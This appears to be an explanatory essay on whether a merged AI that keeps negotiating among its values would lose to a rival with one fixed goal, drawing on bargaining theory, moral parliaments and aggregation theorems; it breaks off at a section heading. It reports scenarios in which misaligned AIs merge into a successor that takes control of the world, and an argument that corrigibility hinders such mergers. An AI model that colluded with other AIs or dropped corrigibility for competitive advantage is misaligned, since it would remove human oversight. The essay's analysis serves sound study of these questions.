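# Would a merged AI that keeps negotiating among its values lose to rivals with one fixed goal?

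## What is a pluralist merged AI, and why might it be at a disadvantage?

A pluralist merged AI is a single system formed from several AIs, whose values all continue to influence what it does. The idea is still theoretical and comes from writing on what very capable AIs with different goals might do when they meet. They could fight, divide the world and guard the border, or combine. A merged AI might then settle on one goal permanently or keep negotiating among its values. Negotiation takes time, so a pluralist system might lose to a fixed-objective rival, a competing AI that pursues one settled goal and doesn't have to negotiate with itself about what to pursue.

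### How AIs could merge

Suppose two AIs want different things and each is strong enough to hurt the other. A war would destroy resources that both could use. If both can predict roughly how the war would end, they do better to agree on a similar division of resources instead of fighting. But either might sign the agreement and then cheat.

One way around this is for the two AIs to design a third together. They bargain over the successor's goals, and each inspects the design. Each then hands over its computers, factories and weapons until the successor holds everything and neither parent has the means to cheat.

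AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a merger. In its darker ending, an American and a Chinese AI, each with goals its makers never intended, propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The public believes Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but its goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. According to a side note, a gradual handover protects each party, because a side that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. The note also acknowledges that checking the replacement on both sides would be tricky and that the whole scheme depends on solving alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers chose.

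Consensus-1 ends the story with no rival, which makes its world a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. The definition doesn't specify how the agency makes decisions, so it could follow one goal or be an assembly whose members disagree.

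### One formula or a standing parliament

An example with three parties makes the choice of design concrete. Three AIs merge, and they disagree about the value of creating new people:

- The total view holds that the best world is the one with the most welfare in sum, however many people share it.
- The person-affecting view cares how life goes for people who exist anyway, and sees no benefit in adding happy people.
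- The critical-level view counts a new life as a gain only if its welfare is above some threshold.

The total view's AI brought 50% of the combined resources to the merger, the person-affecting view's AI 30%, and the critical-level view's AI 20%. The views and percentages come from *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. In the post, the percentages are the shares of people who would hold each view after ideal reflection, and the AI acts as a parliament would if its seats were divided in those proportions.

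The simpler design is a merged utility function. Each view assigns every outcome a number, and the parties agree once, at the merger, on a weighted sum:

W = 0.5 × (total) + 0.3 × (person-affecting) + 0.2 × (critical-level)

From then on the system takes whichever option has the highest W. The weights might reflect what each party brought, or its chance of winning a war. When the parties are splitting a fixed prize and each values every extra unit equally, a party with even a slightly larger weight gets the whole prize. Some proposals therefore have the parties bargain over a lottery among weights and then draw from it once.

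The other design is a moral parliament, in which delegates for the different views bargain and vote. Bostrom (2009) first published the idea in *Moral uncertainty*, as advice for a person unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the person does what the imaginary parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea further in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They favor a voting rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. In a pluralist merged AI, the delegates would be actual parts of the system, and each view's share of seats would depend on the terms of the merger instead of the probability that the view is true.

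The two designs can choose differently. Suppose the three-view AI has a new block of computing power to allocate, and each option gets a score from 0 to 10 under each view. The scores are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Use of the computing power | Total | Person-affecting | Critical-level | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate very many modestly happy people | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
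| Find cures for people now alive | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Simulate a few people with superb lives | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Do some of each | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4.8 |

The option with very many modestly happy people scores highest on the merged utility function, and two of the three parties get nothing. In the parliament, if every delegate votes for its own favorite, the lottery gives the three views average scores of 5, 3 and 2. Doing some of each gives them 6, 4 and 3, so every delegate gains by agreeing to the mixture, provided the agreement is binding.

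A formula with equal weights of one third would also have selected the mixture. But the parties would have had to know at the merger that they wanted those weights, whereas the parliament can find the compromise when the case comes up. Newberry and Ord make the related point that adding up weighted scores tends to select options that score very well under one theory and very badly under another, and to miss the middle ground.

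In Bostrom's original proposal, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. This deception keeps the incentive to compromise and avoids the risk of drawing an option that almost nobody wanted. Newberry and Ord note that delegates in a real parliament would eventually see through it. Delegates inside a merged AI presumably would too, so the system would need an actual lottery or some other voting rule.

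How often the parliament meets also matters. Newberry and Ord consider convening it once to settle every choice the agent will ever face, which they find theoretically clean but hopelessly complex. Convening it for each decision is workable, but the separate decisions can add up to a course that every delegate likes less than some alternative. A merged AI is pluralist in the sense used here because its parliament keeps meeting. If the parliament met once and dissolved, it would leave behind a fixed plan, which to a rival would be hardly different from a merged utility function.

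One reason for a merged AI to keep negotiating among its values is that views can turn out to be wrong. Bentham's Bulldog argues that before people hand important decisions to AIs, they should make sure the AIs are willing to change their values in response to argument. In the example, the critical-level view's ideal world might realize about 1% of the value it could have had, according to the total view, and the total view's ideal world might be worse than having nothing, according to the critical-level view. Parties that fix their weights before anyone has worked out which view is right could make such a mistake permanent.

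The other reason is trust, because adding up scores from different moral views requires someone to decide how many points on one view's scale equal a point on another's. Newberry and Ord observe that there is no widely accepted way to do this. Whoever sets the exchange rate has a large influence on the results, and a view that assigns enormous stakes to everything can outweigh the rest. In a parliament, the number of seats limits each party's influence, and each party uses its influence where it cares most. Bostrom gives the example of a person who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism. This person would live mostly selfishly but might donate some income to reducing existential risk, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away nearly everything else to get that.

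Published scenarios contain pieces of both designs. Consensus-1 in AI 2027 is close to a merged utility function, since its parents fix its goals and then disappear. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up by another writer, describes three AIs that agree to split the resources of space 50/25/25 and build a Consensus-1 to enforce the split. The three then go their separate ways, so this Consensus-1 is more of an arbiter than a merger. Earlier in the story, two of the AIs form something like a pluralist merged AI, a joint entity of hundreds of thousands of copies of both that runs a Chinese AI company from the inside. The joint entity is far more capable than the Chinese AI was alone, because its partner brings better algorithms. Although the story is fiction, it correctly shows that a merger brings in resources and knowledge, which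 have to be weighed against the drawbacks of negotiating.

### Why a single goal might win

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argues in a short post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), that the ability to merge may be part of what makes an AI competitive. Dai expects AIs to coordinate far more easily than humans do, for example by combining their utility functions and becoming one coherent agent. A safety measure that blocks merging would then put an AI at a disadvantage. Dai's example is corrigibility, the property of letting humans shut an AI down or change it. A corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way. The same reasoning seems to apply to an AI that insists on keeping its values open to renegotiation, since a prospective partner cannot be sure what values the merged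 AI would end up with.

Dai went further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Many industries would be more efficient with larger companies, but companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai attributes most of that cost to differences in values: employees pursue their own interests, managers pay to monitor them, and people hide what they know. A company staffed by AGIs that all want what the chief executive wants would avoid nearly all of this and could grow much larger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy. A country whose economy ran this way could outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

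Bostrom made part of this argument earlier in *Superintelligence*, where he pointed out that an AI's modules, unlike human workers, need not have preferences of their own. A pluralist merged AI gives up this advantage because its parts have different preferences by design. Dai's account of hidden information shows how that could hurt. A monopolist who knew what each buyer would pay could charge each one slightly less and never lose a worthwhile sale. But buyers have reason to hide that figure, so the monopolist sets a price that drives some of them away. Delegates have a similar reason to hide how much they care about a decision. If the critical-level delegate admits that it hardly cares, it has less to trade.

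Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized the economies-of-scale argument for a newsletter and discussed it with Dai in the post's comments. He wrote that AGIs aligned to one person would at least remove principal-agent costs (the losses that arise when someone acts for another but wants something else), so economies of scale would dominate and power would become more centralized. Shah found this quite compelling for human-level AGI that does what its operator intends, but he noted that shared values do not remove the problems that arise because different parts of an organization know different things. At large companies, he had agreed with the company's aims but could not easily understand its plan, which was extremely large and complex.

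The reservation matters because a large rival AI with one fixed goal also has to move information among its parts and divide up its work. If those tasks are most of what slows big organizations down, they slow the rival too, and the pluralist system's extra burden is small. Dai thought they slow organizations much less than conflicting values do, and by the end of the exchange Shah mostly agreed. Dai kept some doubt because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly. Neither Dai nor Shah measured these effects. Dai also pointed out that many intellectuals had once concluded from theory that central planning would outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale for arguments of this kind.

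Another part of the exchange is closer to the pluralist case. Shah said that Dai's argument would not hold for an economy of many specialized AI services, which Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, has proposed instead of a single general agent, because services built for different tasks would probably have principal-agent problems with one another. Dai agreed, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to push the world from such services toward a unified AGI. Dai argued that a single self-modifying agent would improve itself faster than a collection of services with the same resources. If so, a system with divided aims falls further behind the longer the contest lasts.

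Shah also asked what "outcompete" means here, since an inefficient company goes bankrupt but an inefficient country usually does not vanish. Dai replied that, short of war, such a country would survive while its share of resources and its bargaining power shrank, until its opinions hardly affected the future. So a pluralist merged AI could lose without being destroyed, keeping all its delegates and procedures but having very little left to decide.

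Some people who work on AI safety argue that the agents that win a long competition are those that stop taking other parties' input into their decisions, because that input does nothing to help them compete. A rule that every agent must look after some group does not help much. The agents most intent on power use as few resources as they can to comply and put the rest into growth, and after many rounds they hold most of the resources. Each reduction in what they do for the group may be small and easy to conceal. On this view, the only protection is a common authority that can detect and punish agents that cheat.

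The reply is that a cooperative whole can be more stable than a set of competitors. The example given is mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells and descend from free-living bacteria that a larger cell absorbed. Becoming parts of one organism can make a partnership last, where a looser one might end with one partner taking over. Similarly, agreements that work among small groups might combine into larger ones that hold.

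It is hard to call this a refutation, because the mitochondrion survived but has little say in what the animal does. A delegate in that position would not make a system pluralist. The sharper claim also has a weakness. Its usual example is humans whose advice is of no use to vastly more capable AIs, but the delegates in a merged AI could be equally capable and could do useful work besides arguing about goals. If the three-view AI expelled its critical-level delegate, it might spend less time negotiating but lose a fifth of its capability.

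The worry therefore raises three separate questions. The first is how large the disadvantage is, which depends on what makes the delegates slow to agree, whether AI delegates could agree almost instantly, and how much delay it takes to lose. The second is whether the disadvantage changes the system's structure, since a pluralist AI under pressure might hand its decisions to one delegate long before a rival defeated it, or might follow Paul Christiano's suggestion of competing now and deliberating later. The third is whether slow negotiation still matters once the rivals are gone, since a delay that would have been fatal during the contest may do a singleton little harm.

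## Why does negotiation take time, and could AI delegates make it nearly free?

The standard theory of bargaining starts from a case in which agreement takes no time. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties divide a prize of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles and try again, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round of delay multiplies the prize's value to the parties by a discount factor, written δ (delta), which is less than 1. If δ is 0.9, a party is equally happy with 90% of the prize now or all of it next round.

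Suppose both parties have the same δ, and call the proposer's share x. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now. It will therefore accept δx today but nothing less. The proposer offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives

x = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 53%. If the rounds are so short that δ is 0.99, the proposer gets 50.25%, and the advantage of going first almost disappears. This derivation assumes that the proposer's share is the same in every round, but *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) proves that no other result is possible if neither party makes threats it would not carry out.

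The parties agree in the first round because each can work out the rest of the negotiation in advance. Another round would bring a similar split of a less valuable prize, so both always prefer some offer today to waiting. Impatience changes the terms of the deal without delaying it. If the proposer's δ is 0.99 and the other party's is 0.9, the proposer gets about 92%. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations that found a similar pattern, with more patient buyers getting lower prices.

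With three or more parties, quick agreement is less certain. If the first party to refuse makes the next proposal, the simplest solution gives the proposer a share of 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ), where n is the number of parties, or 36% for three delegates with δ = 0.9. But Ray shows that once δ is above one half, three parties can rationally settle into many other patterns, some of them wasteful. For example, a delegate might refuse a fair offer because everyone expects the next round to reward the refusal, and that expectation sustains itself.

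Even two fully informed parties may delay agreement if they can hurt each other in the meantime. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) showed this for bargainers whose payoffs during a disagreement depend on what each of them does. If the delegates in a merged AI kept control of their own factories while they argued, they could use deadlock as a tactic. Fixing in advance what the system does until they agree should remove this cause of delay.

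### Hidden preferences

When delegates hide how much they want something, the resulting losses are hard to avoid. Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) considers a seller and a buyer of a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. The paper proves that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade unless an outsider subsidizes it or some party expects to lose by taking part.

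Suppose the person-affecting delegate controls an hour of computing time that the total-view delegate wants to use. Each delegate values the hour at between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Both name a price at the same moment, in votes on later decisions. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how self-interested parties would play this game. A seller who values the hour at v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at v offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

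If the hour is worth 0.4 to the person-affecting delegate (the seller) and 0.6 to the total-view delegate (the buyer), the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48. They do not trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have benefited both. Delegates who bid this way trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. No unsubsidized procedure with voluntary participation does better on average, and an outsider would have to contribute an average of at least 1/6 to make every worthwhile trade happen. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) puts the loss from missed trades at 16% of the possible gains.

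So far the loss consists of missed trades, but it becomes delay when the parties can try again. In about 22% of cases, the parties can tell from the two prices that a trade would have helped both, but the rules require them to walk away. They would rather try again, but if they expect a second attempt, they have less reason to be frank in the first. Ausubel and colleagues show that the limit still applies to long negotiations when both parties discount the future at the same rate. A trade that is certain to happen but loses a tenth of its value to delay counts the same as a 90% chance of trading immediately.

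Bargainers can also use delay as a signal. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) describes bargainers who put off making an offer to show that their position is strong. A party that expects to gain a lot from the deal loses more by waiting, so it concedes earlier. The signal is believable only because the bargainer loses something by waiting, so two delegates on faster computers could exchange a million offers a second without making any of them more credible. If they lose 1% of the prize for each day of delay, a delegate that wants to show it can easily do without 5% of the prize has to wait about five days.

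A pluralist merged AI might avoid much of this loss because its delegates may not be free to leave. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work had found procedures in which each party does best by being honest, every worthwhile trade happens and no outside subsidy is needed. But a party that already knows its own preferences may expect to lose by taking part, and a buyer in a market would then refuse. A delegate that pooled its resources at the merger may have no right to refuse, and if it accepted the procedure before knowing which decisions would come up, it could expect to gain overall. The impossibility result therefore matters most for a merger in which delegates can leave or veto individual decisions.

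The result also fails if everyone knows a trade is worthwhile. If the hour is always worth at most 0.4 to its owner and at least 0.6 to the other delegate, they can trade at 0.5 every time without revealing anything.

### Waiting for someone else to give way

Sometimes everyone knows that a deal is needed, and they only disagree about who should pay for it. Governments with large deficits and high inflation often continue for years with policies that they know have to end. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explained this as a war of attrition, a contest that lasts until one side gives up. With two groups, it goes as follows:

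1. Both groups accept that taxes must rise. The group that gives way will pay more than half of the increase.
2. Until one of them gives way, both suffer from inflation. Each group knows how much it suffers but can only guess how much the other does.
3. At every moment, each group compares the cost of waiting a little longer with what it would save if the other gave way, multiplied by the chance that this happens in the meantime.
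4. Groups that suffer a lot give way early. As time passes without a concession, each side learns that the other is not one of those groups.
5. Eventually the chance of an imminent concession is too small to justify waiting, and one group accepts terms that it could have had at the start.

The program Raymond Poincaré used to end France's inflation in 1926 was quite similar to the one he had tried in 1924. Israel's successful July 1985 program also contained many measures the government had previously rejected. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) later found in a large sample of countries that such reforms were more likely during crises and under governments with a clear majority, as the theory would suggest.

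The delay depends on two conditions that a merged AI could change: uncertainty about which group suffers most from waiting, and an unequal tax burden. If everyone knew which group suffered most, that group would give way immediately, since it could not outlast the others. If the tax increase fell equally on all groups, none would gain by waiting. The more unequal the burden, the longer the expected delay. Suppose the three-view AI has to cut its research spending, and each delegate wants the cuts to fall on the others' projects. If a rule set at the merger divided all cuts in proportion to seats, they would have no reason to wait. But many burdens do not come in divisible units.

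A war of attrition can also start when both parties know how much each loses by waiting. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assumed a small chance that each party is obstinate and will insist on a fixed share forever. An ordinary party can then pretend to be obstinate, and dropping the pretense means giving in.

Levin's (2006) lecture notes, also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, give a formula for how long this lasts. Suppose the total-view and person-affecting delegates each demand 60% of a block of computing power, and the block loses 1% of its value per day. A delegate that gives way gets 40%, so it loses 0.4 percentage points for each day it waits. If the other gives way first, it gains 20 points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the other has at least a 0.4/20, or 2%, chance of giving way each day. In equilibrium each delegate gives way at this rate, so an agreement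 takes about 25 days on average. Neither can expect more than the 40% it could have had on the first day, and the delay wastes a fifth of the block's value on average.

Abreu and Gul proved that this outcome does not depend on the details of the procedure, provided that both parties can make offers frequently, so faster communication would not remove the delay. If the parties can choose among many possible demands, the delay does disappear as obstinacy becomes very unlikely, because a party that asks for too much has to back down almost at once. Each party's share is then inversely proportional to its impatience.

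### What AI delegates could change

Computers can speed up the mechanical part of a negotiation. Three delegates form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950, so talks between every pair soon become a burden for humans. AI delegates could exchange messages very quickly, or send them all to a shared coordinator, unless they were so far apart that signals took minutes or years to arrive. They might still use more rounds than they need. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), language models bargaining with private information took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory.

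Being able to inspect one another would make a larger difference. Researchers study this possibility in open-source game theory, where each player submits a program and the programs read each other before acting. A program can be written to cooperate only if it can prove that the other will too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to programs that can read only part of each other. Greater transparency made more cooperation possible in its test case, the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal.

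Such programs can trust each other's promises, but they may still hide their preferences. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) proposed that programs reveal private information only on certain conditions, and found cases where this leads to full cooperation but unconditional disclosure does not. For example, the total-view delegate might reveal how much it values the hour of computing time, but only to a delegate whose code commits it to charge a price halfway between their two valuations.

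Another arrangement would put temporary copies of two delegates in a sealed computer, where they would tell each other everything and try to reach a deal. If they succeed, the computer releases only the deal, and if they fail, it erases the copies and everything they learned. Human negotiators cannot do this because they cannot forget a secret on demand.

Delegates that understood each other well enough might predict the outcome instead of negotiating. With full information, they could calculate it as Rubinstein did. With hidden preferences, they could let copies of themselves negotiate in a simulation, where 25 days might pass in a few seconds. But a delegate gives up almost nothing by waiting a simulated day, so its willingness to wait wouldn't show how much it wants the deal. If the simulated agreement were binding, every copy would have reason to hold out. The simulation would have to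 use the delegates' actual preferences or penalize them for holding out, perhaps by taking away votes on later decisions.

Those preferences may be hard to read, because an AI's values might be scattered across the billions of numbers in its neural network. Merging AIs might not need a readable formula for their values if they could isolate the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and combine the results. But they would probably still have to understand what those parts do in order to agree on how much weight each AI's values get, or to catch a delegate that exaggerates. AIs whose goals are easy to separate out could merge more easily, so the delegates in an actual merger might be more readable than AIs in general.

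*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, where analyzing an opponent's code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. Language models have since become better at analyzing code, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes models that write programs which read an opponent's code and adapt to it. But a short program for a simple game is far easier to read than the values of a neural network. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that making agents reveal their code may be impractical, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack the abilities their proposal needs.

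Delegates may also prefer not to be inspected, especially if they badly need a deal. Refusing might not protect them for long, because delegates in a strong position would gladly allow inspection, and the others would then assume that any delegate that refused was weak.

Transparency could even reward stubbornness. In Abreu and Gul's model, an ordinary party concedes as soon as it knows the other never will. So a delegate that could make itself truly obstinate, and let the others verify the change, would get what it demanded. If two delegates did this with incompatible demands, they would never agree. The merged AI would therefore need some control over how its delegates modify themselves. This is awkward because it keeps several values partly so that they can change in response to argument, and it would have to tell a sincere change of mind from a bargaining move.

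### How a rival changes the bargaining

A fixed-objective rival makes deadlock bad for all the delegates, but worse for some than for others. Suppose that if the rival won, it would leave people now alive in comfort and use the rest of the universe for a project with nobody in it. The delegate for the total view would lose nearly everything it hoped for, while the delegate for the person-affecting view would lose little. The delegate for the critical-level view would be somewhere in between, because the rival's victory would prevent many excellent lives but also many that fall below that view's threshold.

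Suppose victory is worth 100 points to each delegate, and defeat is worth 0, 90 or 40 points, depending on the delegate. The delegates are deadlocked over a project, and each day of deadlock raises the chance of defeat by 1 percentage point. Getting its way is worth 5 points more to each delegate than giving way. A delegate will wait another day only if the chance that someone else gives way that day is high enough to make up for the added risk of defeat.

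| Delegate | Value of defeat | Cost of a day's deadlock | Chance of a concession needed to keep waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Critical-level | 40 | 0.6 | 12% |
| Person-affecting | 90 | 0.1 | 2% |

A more dangerous rival would speed up agreement. If each day of deadlock raised the chance of defeat by 4 points, the required chances would rise to 80%, 48% and 8%, and every delegate would have more reason to settle. But the person-affecting delegate would still be ten times as willing to wait as the total-view delegate. If everyone knew these numbers, the total-view delegate would give way at once, in this dispute and the next, even though it has 50% of the seats and its opponent has 30%. The economist Rasmusen gives the same intuition for a different bargaining model, in which whoever has the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

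Full transparency would thus save time but give the most influence to the delegate that minds defeat least. If the numbers were secret, the total-view delegate could pretend to mind defeat just as little, and the war of attrition would begin.

Faster agreement also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller loss. In the example where two delegates each demand 60% of a block of computing power, suppose the rival's progress makes the block lose 10% of its value per day instead of 1%. By the same formula, the average delay falls from 25 days to two and a half, but the delegates still waste a fifth of the value because the block loses value ten times as fast.

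The timing of a threat also affects how long negotiation takes. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats*, studied strikes whose costs change as firms hire replacement workers and unions run out of strike funds. They found that when a dispute's costs rise only in the long run, it lasts longer and the parties settle less often in the short run. A rival whose small early lead compounds would create this kind of threat, so the delegates might be slowest to agree early on, when catching up would be easiest.

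One remedy is a deadline. If the delegates haven't agreed within an hour, the merged AI could fall back on Newberry and Ord's proportional lottery. Stalling would then give the person-affecting delegate a 30% chance of getting its way, however little it minded defeat. The system might miss some compromises that a longer negotiation would have found, but negotiating would delay each decision by an hour at most. This would work only if no delegate could block the lottery, which depends on whose consent the system requires.

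## Does negotiating among values make a system less coherent than a single goal?

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, defines coherence as acting consistently with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. A pluralist merged AI can't meet that definition because it has several goals. A narrower definition is more useful here because waste is what matters in a contest. A system is coherent if it doesn't spend resources undoing its earlier choices without having learned something new, and doesn't pass up gains that every delegate would accept.

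### How a majority can go in circles

Suppose the three-view AI has 100 units of computing power in reserve and each delegate has one vote. The delegates can use the reserve to search for cures for people now alive, use it to simulate a new population, or leave it alone. The person-affecting delegate prefers keeping the reserve to running the simulation, because the reserve could still go to cures later. The critical-level delegate wants to save it for a few superb lives, and the simulated people's welfare would be only slightly above its threshold. The scores are invented, and they fall in proportion to the units lost.

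| Use of the computing power | Total | Person-affecting | Critical-level | Weighted sum (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for cures | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Simulate a new population | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Keep it in reserve | 0 | 6 | 10 | 3.8 |

Every change of plan uses up 10 units of computing power. The total and person-affecting delegates vote to start the search for cures. The total and critical-level delegates then vote to replace the search with a simulation, and the person-affecting and critical-level delegates vote to abandon the simulation. The computing power is back in reserve, but only 70 of the original 100 units remain. No delegate has gained, and two have lost 30% of what the reserve was worth to them. Yet each change, even after using up 10 units, left the two delegates that voted for it better off than the plan it replaced.

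The same votes pass in a second round, which leaves 40 units. In the third round, the critical-level delegate prefers keeping the simulation to spending units on another change, so the loop ends with a simulation running on 20 units. A system that maximized the weighted sum would have started the simulation on the first day and run it on 90 units.

All three delegates have consistent rankings, but majority voting produces a cycle, which economists call a Condorcet cycle. Delegates that looked ahead could avoid it. The person-affecting delegate would see that a vote for cures leads to a smaller reserve, and would vote against starting. The distribution of seats can also break the cycle. If the total-view delegate had half the votes, as in the original merger, the motion to abandon the simulation would tie and presumably fail.

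A more general remedy is to forbid the delegates to reopen a question unless they have new information. But this gives a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If the delegates in the example choose between two options, and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, whichever option it is (ignoring the cost of switching). The rule also requires someone to judge whether an argument is new.

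Newberry and Ord's proportional lottery needs a similar rule. With seat shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, two draws on the same question would favor different delegates 62% of the time. The system therefore has to stick with the result of the first draw.

### What a fixed weighted sum guarantees

A weighted sum can't produce circular preferences, because it gives every option a single number. If the simulation scores higher than the cures and the cures score higher than the reserve, the simulation must score higher than the reserve. The system will change plans only when it learns something that changes the scores enough to make switching worthwhile.

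In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a merged system acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' utilities if it meets three conditions. First, the parties must agree on the probabilities of all outcomes. Second, each party and the merged system must maximize expected utility, which means valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Third, whenever every party prefers one option to another, the system must too.

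An example shows how another rule can go wrong. Suppose a system judges each outcome by the score of its less satisfied delegate. It can choose an outcome that gives both of its delegates 4 points, or flip a coin that gives one of them 10 points and the other nothing. Each delegate expects 5 points from the coin flip and would rather have it. But someone gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so the system values the flip at 0 and takes the 4 points. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the point to an AI that serves many people, and warns that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead it to a choice that is bad for all of them. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.)

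The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. It also assumes much of what it seems to prove, because it assumes the system maximizes expected utility, and such a system is already coherent in most respects. Someone who thinks a lottery is fairer than giving the prize to one party would reject that assumption, since an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to the best of its prizes. But both delegates still lose in the coin-flip example, even if one rejects the theorem's premises.

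### When the parties disagree about facts

The condition that the parties share beliefs is crucial. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler describe earlier results showing that when beliefs differ, no method of this kind can respect every unanimous preference without making one party a dictator.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so before they see the cake, both prefer the second plan.

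A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it splits the cake whatever the color. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if her weight is lower, Bob does. Critch and Russell prove that every fixed weighting leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet would, even if the robot uses the color to break ties.

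The plan they want is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for one party without being worse for another. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives the rule that every such plan has to follow:

1. The parties agree on starting weights.
2. After each observation, the system multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to that observation.
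3. For each possible action, the system estimates how well it would serve each party's goals, using that party's own beliefs.
4. The system takes the action with the highest weighted total, assuming that it will follow the same rule later.

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1 so that they add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. When the parties share beliefs, step 2 multiplies every weight by the same number, so the priorities stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

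Small differences in forecasting skill add up. If two delegates start with equal weights, and one gives a 60% chance to each of ten events that then happen while the other gives 50%, the better forecaster ends up with about 86% of the weight. An outsider would see the system favor one delegate's projects in the spring and drop them by the autumn, although neither delegate had changed its goals. While this could look like the majority cycle, the delegates all agreed in advance to what amounts to a series of bets, and they estimated that a fixed weighted sum would be worse for them.

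It is uncertain how much a merged AI would gain from this. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. Whatever the true chance that it is red, their combined score averages 30 points if they bet and 40 if they split the cake. Gilboa and colleagues use a weaker unanimity condition, which leads to a system that averages the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, it would put the chance of red at 50% and split the cake. Delegates in a merged AI could also pool their data, which might remove many of their disagreements. Critch assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and suggests that a party might trade some of its weight for information the other has.

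Critch's rule also gives a party's values more influence when its factual predictions are more accurate. The critical-level delegate could lose nearly all its influence because it predicted chip prices badly, which has no bearing on whether its view of new lives is correct. Critch notes that mixing fact and value this way is often considered an error. The rule requires the parties to report their beliefs honestly and the losers to accept the result. Critch and Russell mention that parties may be less willing to uphold a contract once its bets have been settled, and they leave the case where the parties keep some control over the system to future work. In a pluralist merged AI, a delegate that lost a bet could use its remaining votes to reopen the deal.

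The result counts against fixed weights but only weakly supports continued negotiation, because the parties could write the rule for shifting weights into the merged AI at the start. The AI could then apply the rule without consulting delegates. A fixed-objective rival formed this way would get the benefit of the bets without the delay of negotiating.

### Systems in which every delegate has a veto

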